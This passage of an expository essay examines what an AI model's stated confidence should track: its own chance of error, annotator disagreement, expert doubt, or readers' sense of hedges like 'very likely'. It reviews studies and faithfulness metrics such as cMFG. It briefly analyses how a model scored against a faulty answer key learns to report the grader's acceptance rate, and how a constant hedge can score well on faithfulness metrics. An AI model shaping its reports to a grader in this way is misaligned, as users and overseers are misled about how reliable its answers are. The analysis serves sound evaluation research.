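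Smaller models do worse. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged. Because the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

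The rule describes what a model should do to maximize its score, so these failures don't refute it. Applying the threshold outside the model can help. When Moon did this using confidence figures adjusted to fit the record of right answers, scores at a threshold of 0.5 were higher than with the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 versions. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, an incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its own chance of success.

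### Three meanings of "difficult"

A model's statement that a question is difficult could mean that the model is likely to get it wrong, that most people or models get it wrong, or that nobody can settle it. On this view, the model's expressed doubt should match only the first of these, its own chance of being wrong, which can differ greatly from the other two.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialities considerably longer. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, while the four other AI agents in the study averaged 32. If Astra had hedged according to how hard physicists or other agents find such problems, it would have expressed doubt about answers that were nearly all correct.

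A question's difficulty for other models can still be useful evidence. If a model knows nothing else about its chances on the bridge question, the fact that only 20% of other models get it right is a good reason for doubt. Under a squared-error reward, the model should use that fact but give it less weight as it gets better information about its own reliability.

Questions that nobody can settle need different treatment. Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example. In a summary of their work, they argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable. If a fire had destroyed every record of the bridge, 1931 might still be the right year, but no one could mark it right or wrong. The useful reply would be "No surviving record gives the date", which someone can check.

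This kind of difficulty can also change suddenly. The Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, was open until September 2026, and Chandra and colleagues now list it among the problems AI agents have solved. A model trained before then to say that nobody knows the answer would be out of date, even if its doubt matched the experts' at the time.

Lin and colleagues also consider calibration important for statements whose truth no one knows yet, such as economic forecasts and answers to open scientific problems. But a model's record of right and wrong answers can only come from settled questions. Applying that record to open questions assumes that the model will be right just as often at the same level of confidence, though open questions may well be harder.

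### Calibrated on average

One objection is that an average can hide large errors on individual questions, as it would if the bridge model attached 54% to every answer. Kalai and colleagues describe three calibration tests, using a weather forecaster as the example. The weakest requires the average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days. A stricter test requires the average forecast and the share of rainy days to match on days when the forecast is above some threshold. The strictest requires the share of rainy days to match the forecast at every forecast value. A forecaster who gives the year's average chance of rain every day passes all three tests.

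In the GPT-3 experiment, the constant figure had a calibration error of 8.5 on multiplication and division, against 19.0 for the percentages the trained model stated. Someone choosing by calibration alone would have picked the constant, though it carried no information about which answers to check.

This is a good objection to using calibration as the only measure. It is a weaker objection to the target, if the target is the chance of being right given all the information the model can use. In the example of the 1,000 bridges, the model that can tell recalling from guessing has a clearly lower squared error. But a good score doesn't guarantee that the confidence fits a particular question. A model that can't distinguish "10 × 10" from other two-digit multiplications will understate its chance of getting it right, and a user who asks only that question doesn't benefit from the model's confidence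 being accurate on average.

A model's record also depends on which questions it was tested on. Moon adjusted models' confidence to fit their record on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, then used the adjusted confidence to decide when the models should answer questions from another set, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When confidence was adjusted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too low. A developer who reports that "answers like this are right 80% of the time" needs to know that users ask questions similar to those tested, which is hard to ensure for a general-purpose assistant.

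### When the answer key is wrong

A record of how often answers are right is only as accurate as the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had missed several problems besides the one it actually got wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems matched the corrected solutions.

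Larger audits show that this problem isn't limited to one test. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check apparent model errors on six benchmarks. On the three drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, keys or marking, and four to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the questions, since only 116 of the original 202 remained. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions in the exam. They accepted 668 as released and repaired 1,143, but couldn't determine whether the other 689 were sound.

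Such errors change what a model learns to report. Suppose the marking rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones. The report that maximizes the squared-error reward is then

$$q=p(1-a)+(1-p)b,$$

which is the chance that the marker will accept the answer. If a model is right 95% of the time and the marking wrongly rejects a fifth of its right answers, it should report 76% to maximize its reward. It would appear perfectly calibrated against the key, while users would see much more doubt than the answers deserved. The problem grows as models improve, because faulty marking then accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors.

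A defender can reply that the target is still the truth and that developers should repair the key. The physics audits show that this is possible, but they are more likely to catch right answers that the key rejects than wrong answers that it accepts. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which the key had rejected all of one model's attempts. Chandra and colleagues likewise looked again because the model disagreed with the experts. Suppose the bridge model had instead learned the wrong date, 1913, from a much-copied web page, and its developers had taken their key from the same page. The model's answer would match the key, so nobody would have a reason to look again. Each repetition of the wrong date would count as a success, and the record would support stating it with more confidence.

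## The view that doubt should follow people's doubt and people's usage

Some questions, unlike the year a bridge was built, have no single right answer, because people who understand them perfectly well answer differently. In one version of the third position, a model should report how people divide on such questions. In another, it should convey the doubt of the relevant experts on open questions. A separate argument is that a model should use phrases like "very likely" as its readers do, because readers decide what those phrases convey. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

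### Questions on which people differ

In natural language inference, a standard test for language models, annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first is "A man in a hard hat is standing on a bridge" and the second is "The man is at work". Sixty of 100 annotators choose "neither", while the other 40 say the second follows, because people rarely wear hard hats outside work. The two groups disagree about how much a reader may infer, though both have read the sentences correctly.

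Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that when annotators split 60 to 40 between two labels, a model should output 0.6 and 0.4. Their starting requirement is hard to reject: a model that predicts exactly how people divide should count as perfectly calibrated. The usual calibration error doesn't meet this requirement because researchers normally count an answer as right if it matches the majority label, and a model that predicts the split exactly always picks that label. On 100 items that all split 60 to 40, its accuracy would be 100% and its average confidence 0.6, for an error of 0.4. To bring the error to zero, it would have to give 100% to a label that 40% of people reject.

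The same thing happens with real data. ChaosNLI is a set of inference items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, with 100 fresh judgments for each. On one part of it, simply repeating the recorded human split gave a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model that Baan and colleagues had trained on the task. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities cut its error to 0.03 but hardly brought it closer to the annotators. To measure that distance, Baan and colleagues used

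$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x)-\pi_c(x)\bigr|,$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the model's probability for label $c$ and $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of people who chose it. A model that gave 0.9 and 0.1 on the hard-hat item would be 0.3 away. RoBERTa's average distance only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and a random 20 of the 100 votes gave a much better estimate of the full split.

The case for this view is strongest where the minority's opinion matters in itself. If 40% of people find a post hateful, a moderation system that reports "not hateful, 99%" leaves out a disagreement its operators need to know about, even if its labels always match the majority's.

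However, this view applies only where the disagreement is legitimate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of variation in labels: annotators can differ in what they think the right label is, and they can express that judgment unreliably. The paper writes annotator $i$'s view of item $j$ as $\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is a shared value and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's personal departure from it. Labelling errors are added separately. A model should reproduce the personal departures but not the labelling errors. For the date of a bridge, there are no legitimate departures to reproduce, since a local who says 1928 when the town built it in 1931 is just mistaken.

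### Two meanings of 0.6

Even where a split is legitimate, readers can't tell from a bare probability that it describes one. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers sometimes read the same number as the chance that the model is right and sometimes as the share of people who would choose a label.

The hard-hat item shows how the same prediction can hide different amounts of uncertainty about how people read a sentence. Let $\theta$ be the share of people who say the sentence leaves the matter open. One model assigns all its probability to $\theta$ = 0.6. Another is much less certain and assigns equal probability to 0.9 and 0.3. Each model's probability that the next annotator will say "open" is its average value of $\theta$, which is 0.6 for the first model and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for the second.

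| | Sure that people split 60 to 40 | Unsure whether it is 90 to 10 or 30 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next annotator says "open" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that most people say "open" | 1 | 0.5 |
| A sentence it would justify | "About 60% of people would say this is open." | "I don't know how most people would read this." |

Asking another hundred people wouldn't change the first model's figure but would move the second's towards 0.9 or 0.3. Baan and colleagues conclude that a single distribution shouldn't represent both the variation among people and the model's chance of error. They would use it for the variation and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with another model trained to predict the original model's mistakes. A chatbot can express both more easily than a classifier because it can put them in a sentence, such as "About 60% of people would call this open,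 though that figure is a guess."

People can also disagree without being in doubt. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators judge each of 225 inference items and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When all five agreed, their average confidence was 5.4. On the 39 items where they split three to two, it was 4.7. Their confidence was slightly lower when they disagreed, but most were still fairly sure of their answers. If a model responded to such a split with "I'm not sure", it would express a doubt that few of the annotators had, whereas "People disagree about this" would be accurate.

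### Whether models are unsure where people disagree

If models were uncertain about only the items that people disagree on, the distinction would matter less in practice, since one signal could stand in for the other. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested this with 29 models, 24 of them small and five with about a billion parameters. They trained the models on three datasets: SNLI and MNLI, two collections of inference items for which ChaosNLI supplies 100 judgments per item, and DynaSent, a collection of texts judged positive, negative or neutral, with five judgments per text.

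They then ranked the items by how much annotators disagreed and compared that ranking with several taken from the models. Some were based on the models' confidence and others on training dynamics, such as how early in training a model settles on the majority label, on the theory that models learn easy items first. The figures below are rank correlations for the five larger models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

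| Measure taken from the models | SNLI | MNLI | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of their probabilities | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Share of models that miss the majority label | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| How late in training they settle on the majority label | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The small models did somewhat better on SNLI, where the highest correlation was 0.44, but on MNLI their entropy did not correlate with human disagreement (−0.01). The measures that did best also needed the majority label, which nobody has for a new question.

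One reason is that the models often agreed on a label when people didn't. They could also be as confident about items most of them got wrong as about items most of them got right. Still, human disagreement helped predict the models' errors. On SNLI, if you pick one item that most of the larger models missed and one that most got right, the missed item had divided people more about two times in three. So someone who wants doubt to match a model's track record has a reason to use annotator disagreement as one clue among others.

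Training on the annotators' distribution instead of the majority label helped only a little. On DynaSent it raised the correlation for the larger models' entropy from 0.12 to 0.20. Five judgments give only a rough estimate of how people divide, which would lower any correlation, and the models were small and had little tuning. But later results look similar. Across 13 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, Riedler and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.24 between the models' entropy and human uncertainty on text items, and 0.15 when an image replaced the first sentence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares the stated confidence of six models with the spread of five people's politeness ratings. No correlation exceeds 0.14 in absolute value, and the only statistically significant ones are positive, so those models were slightly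 more confident where people disagreed more.

People's disagreement may still be the right target, but this evidence shows that a model won't hit it by reporting its own uncertainty. Asking the model directly about people works better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how people would label hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The researchers either asked for the proportion of annotators who would choose a label, or asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the replies. Asking for the proportion tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 matched settings. On the most divisive items, models that had learned to reason on problems with a single checkable answer came closer to the human split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

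### The doubt of experts

The case for tracking experts' doubt is strongest on open questions. These questions have no answer key, and a model may assert a conjecture in every sample just because the writers of its training text tended to assume it. Specialists know which attempts have failed and what the partial results establish. When they say that nobody knows the answer, a model without evidence of its own should normally say so too.

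The Riemann hypothesis shows how this can go wrong. This 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a mathematical function has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had made progress on a related problem. Claude raised the known minimum share of zeros that fit the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from the approaches in that work to the hypothesis itself.

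On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's mathematical library, certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and used a second, independently written checker on everything the theorems depend on. Neither checker found an error. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, a model that had learned its doubt from the August articles and could not search would now be out of date.

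A defender can say that an AI's doubt was always meant to track what experts doubt now, and that old articles are a poor way to find that out. That seems right. The experts who checked the proof had stopped doubting it by 21 November, and a model that followed them would have changed its answer that day. When a model repeats other people's doubt, it should therefore give a source and a date. "Nobody knows whether it's true" is no longer correct, but "As of August 2026, nobody had published a proof" still is, and it tells the reader what to check.

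The model should also keep track of what the experts were doubting. Maynard's remark concerned the approaches in the August work, so the November proof refutes it only if those approaches led to the proof. A model that shortened the remark to "experts think a proof is a long way off" would have reported a forecast that Maynard did not make. Some doubt also remained after the proof, because mathematicians could be certain that the theorem held and still be unable to follow why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was still a working draft on 22 November, and it stated 13 steps without proving them.

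A more serious problem for this view arises in the period just before the release. Anyone with the finished Lean files could have checked them by computer while the rest of the profession still regarded the problem as open. A model with access to those files that reported the profession's doubt would have withheld the best available evidence on the question. Expert doubt is a good target as long as the experts know more than the model. When the model has evidence they lack, it should say what that evidence is and that the experts haven't seen it.

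### What readers take hedges to mean

The argument from wording doesn't depend on who knows more. A phrase conveys what its readers take it to mean, whatever the writer intended. Ulmer and colleagues think that people who chat with a model will probably always treat it as something like a person and read its hedges as they would a person's. A model that uses "probably" in some private sense will therefore mislead them. Ulmer and colleagues want models to imitate the way people communicate uncertainty, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty, but not to seem more human in other respects. The imitation is meant to limit the harm from people's tendency to treat models as human, which they doubt anyone can remove.

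Ulmer and colleagues add that people are less able to guard against misplaced confidence from a machine than from a person. Listeners judge how reliable a human speaker is and whether the claim is plausible. Chatbot users can't see how the model reached its answer, and they often ask because they don't know the subject, so they have to rely more on the wording. A model can hedge well without losing its users' trust. In the psychological studies they review, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who had hedged held up better.

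They ask in particular for consistency. People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use it consistently, so colleagues can learn to interpret one another. Ulmer and colleagues found that a model's usage shifts with the topic or the role it is playing, which keeps people from learning to interpret it in the same way. They also want models to explain why they are uncertain and to adapt their wording to the user, since people with different tolerance for risk will act differently on the same hedge.

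Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, measured how far the use of uncertainty phrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from how people use them. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o use such phrases in answering questions from the science question set SciQ, and fitted the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

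| Phrase | Value people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By these figures, answers marked "very likely" were right far less often than a reader would expect, and "I think" was the safer sign. The exact values deserve some caution. GPT-4o didn't supply them, so they describe how its phrases corresponded to correct answers on one dataset, not what it "means" by them. They also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests rescaling, and a phrase that the model seldom used could get an extreme value from a handful of answers. The human reading still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems,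 it did worse than chance.

There are two ways to close such a gap. Duan and colleagues interpret each phrase according to how the model uses it, so software can read GPT-4o's "very likely" as 0.36. That suits a program that filters answers, but a person reading the answer doesn't know what the phrase means for that model. For people, the model has to change its usage, which is what Ulmer and colleagues want.

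Models have trouble choosing words for a probability even when they don't have to work it out. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, samples from a simulated forecast and had them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models mostly chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They did considerably worse when they had to describe how certain the forecast itself was. They still had trouble when given the key figures directly, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning numbers into words. The scoring also penalized models for leaving phrases unused, which may account for part of the result.

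Following human convention is hard because the meaning of a phrase varies with the topic and the reader. In research that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If a model uses the same phrase for both, patients will come away with different probabilities. To convey the same probability, it has to vary the phrase, which conflicts with the demand for consistency. Using a number avoids this problem, and listeners tend to prefer numbers, although speakers prefer words. Experts and the public also read probability phrases differently, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note, so a model's wording has to depend on which group it is writing for.

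People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. They soften claims to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to protect themselves in case they are wrong. A model that copied all of this would be vaguer with important people than with unimportant ones, given the same evidence. A model should imitate human usage only where it conveys how likely something is.

### Usage without a target

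Defenders of the other two positions can accept nearly all of the argument from wording. Even if everyone agrees that "very likely" conveys about 85%, they can still disagree about whether that figure should be the share of the model's samples in which the answer is 1931, the share of its past answers that were right, or the share of locals who would answer 1931.

Usage settles some cases, but not always in favour of other people's doubt. In ordinary English, "I'm not sure" reports the speaker's doubt and "historians aren't sure" reports the historians'. A model that says "I'm not sure" because annotators were split, or because mathematicians were still waiting for a proof, breaks the convention it was supposed to follow. The convention also doesn't allow it to drop its hedge about the bridge just because nine in ten locals know the year. If it knows that they do, it can write, "I lean towards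 1931, but most people in the town could tell you for certain."

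## How to test whether stated confidence is faithful

To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual confidence, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. Yona and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2024, and many later tests build on it. Their method compares what the model wrote with what it writes when asked again, so it needs neither an answer key nor access to the model's internals.

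### Scoring one answer

For a short factual question, the procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers once. A second language model, acting as a judge, extracts the claim without its hedges, so "I think they built it in 1931" becomes "they built it in 1931".
2. The judge scores the claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, going only by the wording. In one of the examples in its instructions, a claim that starts with "I think" gets 0.8.
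3. The model answers the question 20 more times, and the judge decides whether each new answer contradicts the claim. Intrinsic confidence is the share that don't.
4. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence.

If an answer makes $n$ claims, with decisiveness $d_i$ and intrinsic confidence $c_i$, the definition averages the gaps:

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i-c_i|.$$

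Counting contradictions avoids the trouble that semantic entropy had with the BSkyB launch, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other.

Suppose the developers ask the model about three bridges in the same town. The decisiveness scores here are invented, except for the 0.8 for "I think".

| Answer | Decisiveness | New answers that contradict it | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
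|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They built the river bridge in 1931." | 1.0 | 8 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "I think they built the railway bridge in 1887." | 0.8 | 5 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| "I'm really not sure, but the footbridge may date from 1962." | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The footbridge answer scores worst because the model gave 1962 every time and still sounded doubtful. The scores don't depend on whether any of the three years is right.

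Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to judge both decisiveness and confidence, and checked both against human judgments. Its decisiveness scores for hedged answers broadly agreed with the probabilities that people in a survey assigned to the same phrases. On 100 examples, the confidence scores based on its verdicts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

### Scoring a model

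The simplest score for a model is its average faithfulness over many questions, but this depends heavily on how often the model is sure. Suppose a model is fully confident in 90 answers, has a confidence of 0.3 in another ten, and states all 100 without hedging. Its average is 0.93, even though it expressed no doubt about the ten answers it was unsure of.

Yona and colleagues therefore also calculate conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins, so that the few uncertain answers count as much as the many certain ones. In the example, only two bins contain answers, and their averages of 1.0 and 0.3 give a cMFG of 0.65.

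They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, which asks about mostly obscure people and works, and on Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best results were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, whose prompt also included examples of good hedging. Adding such examples to Gemini Ultra's prompt lowered its score on the same questions to 0.53. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

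Asking a model to hedge can also change its answer. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, one model said, without hedging, that it was Harold Pinter. With the hedging prompt, it said it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. So comparing prompts doesn't always compare two wordings of the same claim.

### What a constant hedge would score

A model can get a respectable cMFG without taking any account of its confidence. Suppose it words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$. Because the score gives equal weight to every confidence level $v$ from 0 to 1, it comes to

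$$\int_0^1\bigl(1-|d-v|\bigr)\,dv=\tfrac{1}{2}+d(1-d).$$

| Wording that ignores confidence | cMFG, calculated from the definition |
|---|---|
| State every answer flatly | 0.50 |
| Choose at random between full decisiveness and none | 0.50 |
| Begin every answer with "I think" (0.8) | 0.66 |
| Pick any level of decisiveness at random | 0.67 |
| Call every answer "fifty-fifty" | 0.75 |

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness doesn't depend on its confidence, whether it is always decisive or decisive to a random degree. The calculation gives 0.5 for the model that is always decisive, but for the random one only if each answer is either fully decisive or not decisive at all. They didn't test a constant hedge, but by this calculation, always saying "fifty-fifty" would have scored higher than every model in their study, and GPT-4 would have scored slightly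 higher than it did by putting "I think" before every answer.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, point out another fault. If a model's confidence never falls below 0.6, the lower bins are empty. Depending on how researchers fill them, even a perfectly faithful model can score well below 1. Their revised score, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence the model shows. It puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin by its width.

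The revision still rewards a constant hedge. If confidence runs from $a$ to $b$ and every answer makes one claim, a model that always uses the midpoint scores $1-(b-a)/4$. This score is never below 0.75, and it is 0.9 for a range of 0.6 to 1. A model that states everything flatly would score 0.8 on that range, so a cMFG* of 0.8 could come from a model that hedges well or from one that never hedges.

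Newer models have not clearly passed this mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports cMFG* scores, averaged over ten datasets, for three of them given a prompt designed to make their hedges faithful. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. Some tasks call for longer answers, for which the minimum of 0.75 doesn't strictly hold, and these models already have successors. Still, the scores are no evidence that the models' hedges carried information about their confidence.

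### Closeness and correlation

Measuring the correlation between stated and intrinsic confidence exposes a model that always hedges the same way, since its wording doesn't change with its confidence. But a model that states 91%, 95% and 99% when its intrinsic confidence is 10%, 50% and 90% has a perfect correlation, even though its first figure is 81 percentage points too high. A test of faithfulness therefore also needs to measure the gap between stated and intrinsic confidence.

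In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence, internal confidence and calibration of 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The models rated their own confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135.

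The measures also gave conflicting results. Compared with base models, which have only had pretraining, models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation (0.17 against 0.12, which could be chance). But the gap between their stated and intrinsic confidence was larger, and their stated confidence had a higher calibration error (0.29 against 0.19). A wider spread of stated scores also went with both a higher correlation and larger gaps. Using the whole scale gives a model more room to distinguish its answers than using only 8, 9 and 10, but it also makes larger gaps possible.

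Averaging before calculating the correlation makes models look much better. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both kinds of confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found a larger difference in older models that labelled their answers "certain" or "uncertain". On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's labels had a correlation of 0.22 with its word probabilities. After the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by probability and averaged each group, the correlation was 0.95. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to check a single answer.

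Stated confidence can be useful even if it tracks accuracy only loosely. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and took a vote. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. The weights only had to be somewhat higher for better answers, even if an "8" didn't mean an 80% chance of being correct.

### Letting the model define its own hedges

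The faithfulness score depends on how people interpret hedges. A model that consistently wrote "perhaps" when its samples agreed 90% of the time would score badly, even though its wording would track its confidence. It would mislead readers because it used "perhaps" in an unusual sense, not because its words were unconnected to its confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for private codes in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge a model used at least ten times on a dataset, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence, measured by re-sampling, in the sentences containing it. They then tested how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

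When the values and the sentences came from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they came from different datasets, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A hedge's value also tended to rise with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with a correlation of at least 0.6 for eight of the 13 models. "Likely" therefore tended to go with more confidence on easy datasets than on hard ones. To decode it, a reader would have to know how hard the questions were for the model.

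A model's errors can also be small because its hedges all mean roughly the same thing. Their values are then easy to predict, but the reader learns little from them, just as if the model always used the same hedge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all went with similar levels of confidence, and their order from least to most confident varied considerably between datasets (the average rank correlation was 0.32).

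Most of the other models seemed to keep their hedges in a stable order, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models could distinguish answers that needed a hedge from answers that didn't, but were much less consistent in choosing between hedges.

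Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had earlier run a similar test against the answer key. They defined a hedge's value as the percentage of answers containing it that were correct. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers on a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 were correct, so the phrase's value was 65%. Across seven models and seven datasets, the average calibration error was 8% when the values came from the same dataset and 18% when they came from a different one. The hedges' ranking was also unstable, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

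This second test concerns how often the model's answers are right, so a model could pass it and still misreport its internal state. But both tests imply that software that converts a model's "likely" into a number needs a separate conversion table for each kind of question. A table made from trivia questions may be badly wrong for law or medicine.

### Three estimates of the same reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and users often read it as a sign of how carefully the model has thought. Gani and colleagues score each step of the chain separately, using three estimates of intrinsic confidence. Re-sampling whole chains doesn't work well because two attempts at the same problem rarely go through the same steps.

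- *Re-sampling* keeps the question and all earlier steps fixed, has the model write the next part ten times, and counts how many versions are consistent with the original step.
- *DeepConf* measures how sharply the model's probabilities favour one next token over its closest rivals, averaged over the step.
- *RCC* (recurrent confidence chain) combines the probabilities of the tokens the model chose with information from its hidden states, the internal activations that link a step to the one before. It also carries over part of the confidence from earlier steps, so early doubt lowers the figure for later ones.

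The study covers seven models and five datasets, from competition mathematics to legal reasoning. Gani and colleagues applied all three estimates to two of the models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlations in the last column are averages across models, tasks and prompts.

| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B, cMFG* | QwQ-32B, cMFG* | Rank correlation with decisiveness, by step |
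|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| DeepConf | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Re-sampling | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is the more faithful model by RCC and DeepConf, but QwQ-32B is very slightly ahead by re-sampling. The estimates can also disagree about the direction of the error. On the competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average decisiveness was 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.91 by DeepConf, which would make its wording too cautious, and 0.73 by re-sampling, which would make it too bold. A developer trying to correct the model wouldn't know whether to add hedges or remove them.

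Part of the disagreement comes from the scales. DeepConf's raw figure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8, a number they chose from the range they saw in early experiments, and cap the result at 1. A step with a raw figure of 7.2 gets a confidence of 0.9. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.72 and changed the gap between that score and the model's wording, even though the model was the same. This choice barely affects the rank correlation, which depends only on which steps rank higher. But the correlations also differ, so scale can't be the whole explanation. The three methods measure different things. For example, a model can be nearly certain of its next word while writing a step, yet write a different step if it started again.

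Finding a single confidence for a model to report is therefore hard for reasons beyond temperature settings and the phrasing of the question. Anyone who claims that a model's stated confidence is faithful should say which estimate of its confidence they used, and the claim is more convincing if it holds for more than one estimate.

The researchers compared ordinary instruction-following models with versions of the same models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The Llama version picked up hesitation and self-correction, and its decisiveness on a set of graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Yet its estimated confidence rose slightly by both RCC and DeepConf, and its faithfulness score, cMFG* by RCC, dropped from 0.82 to 0.53.

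### What these tests can miss

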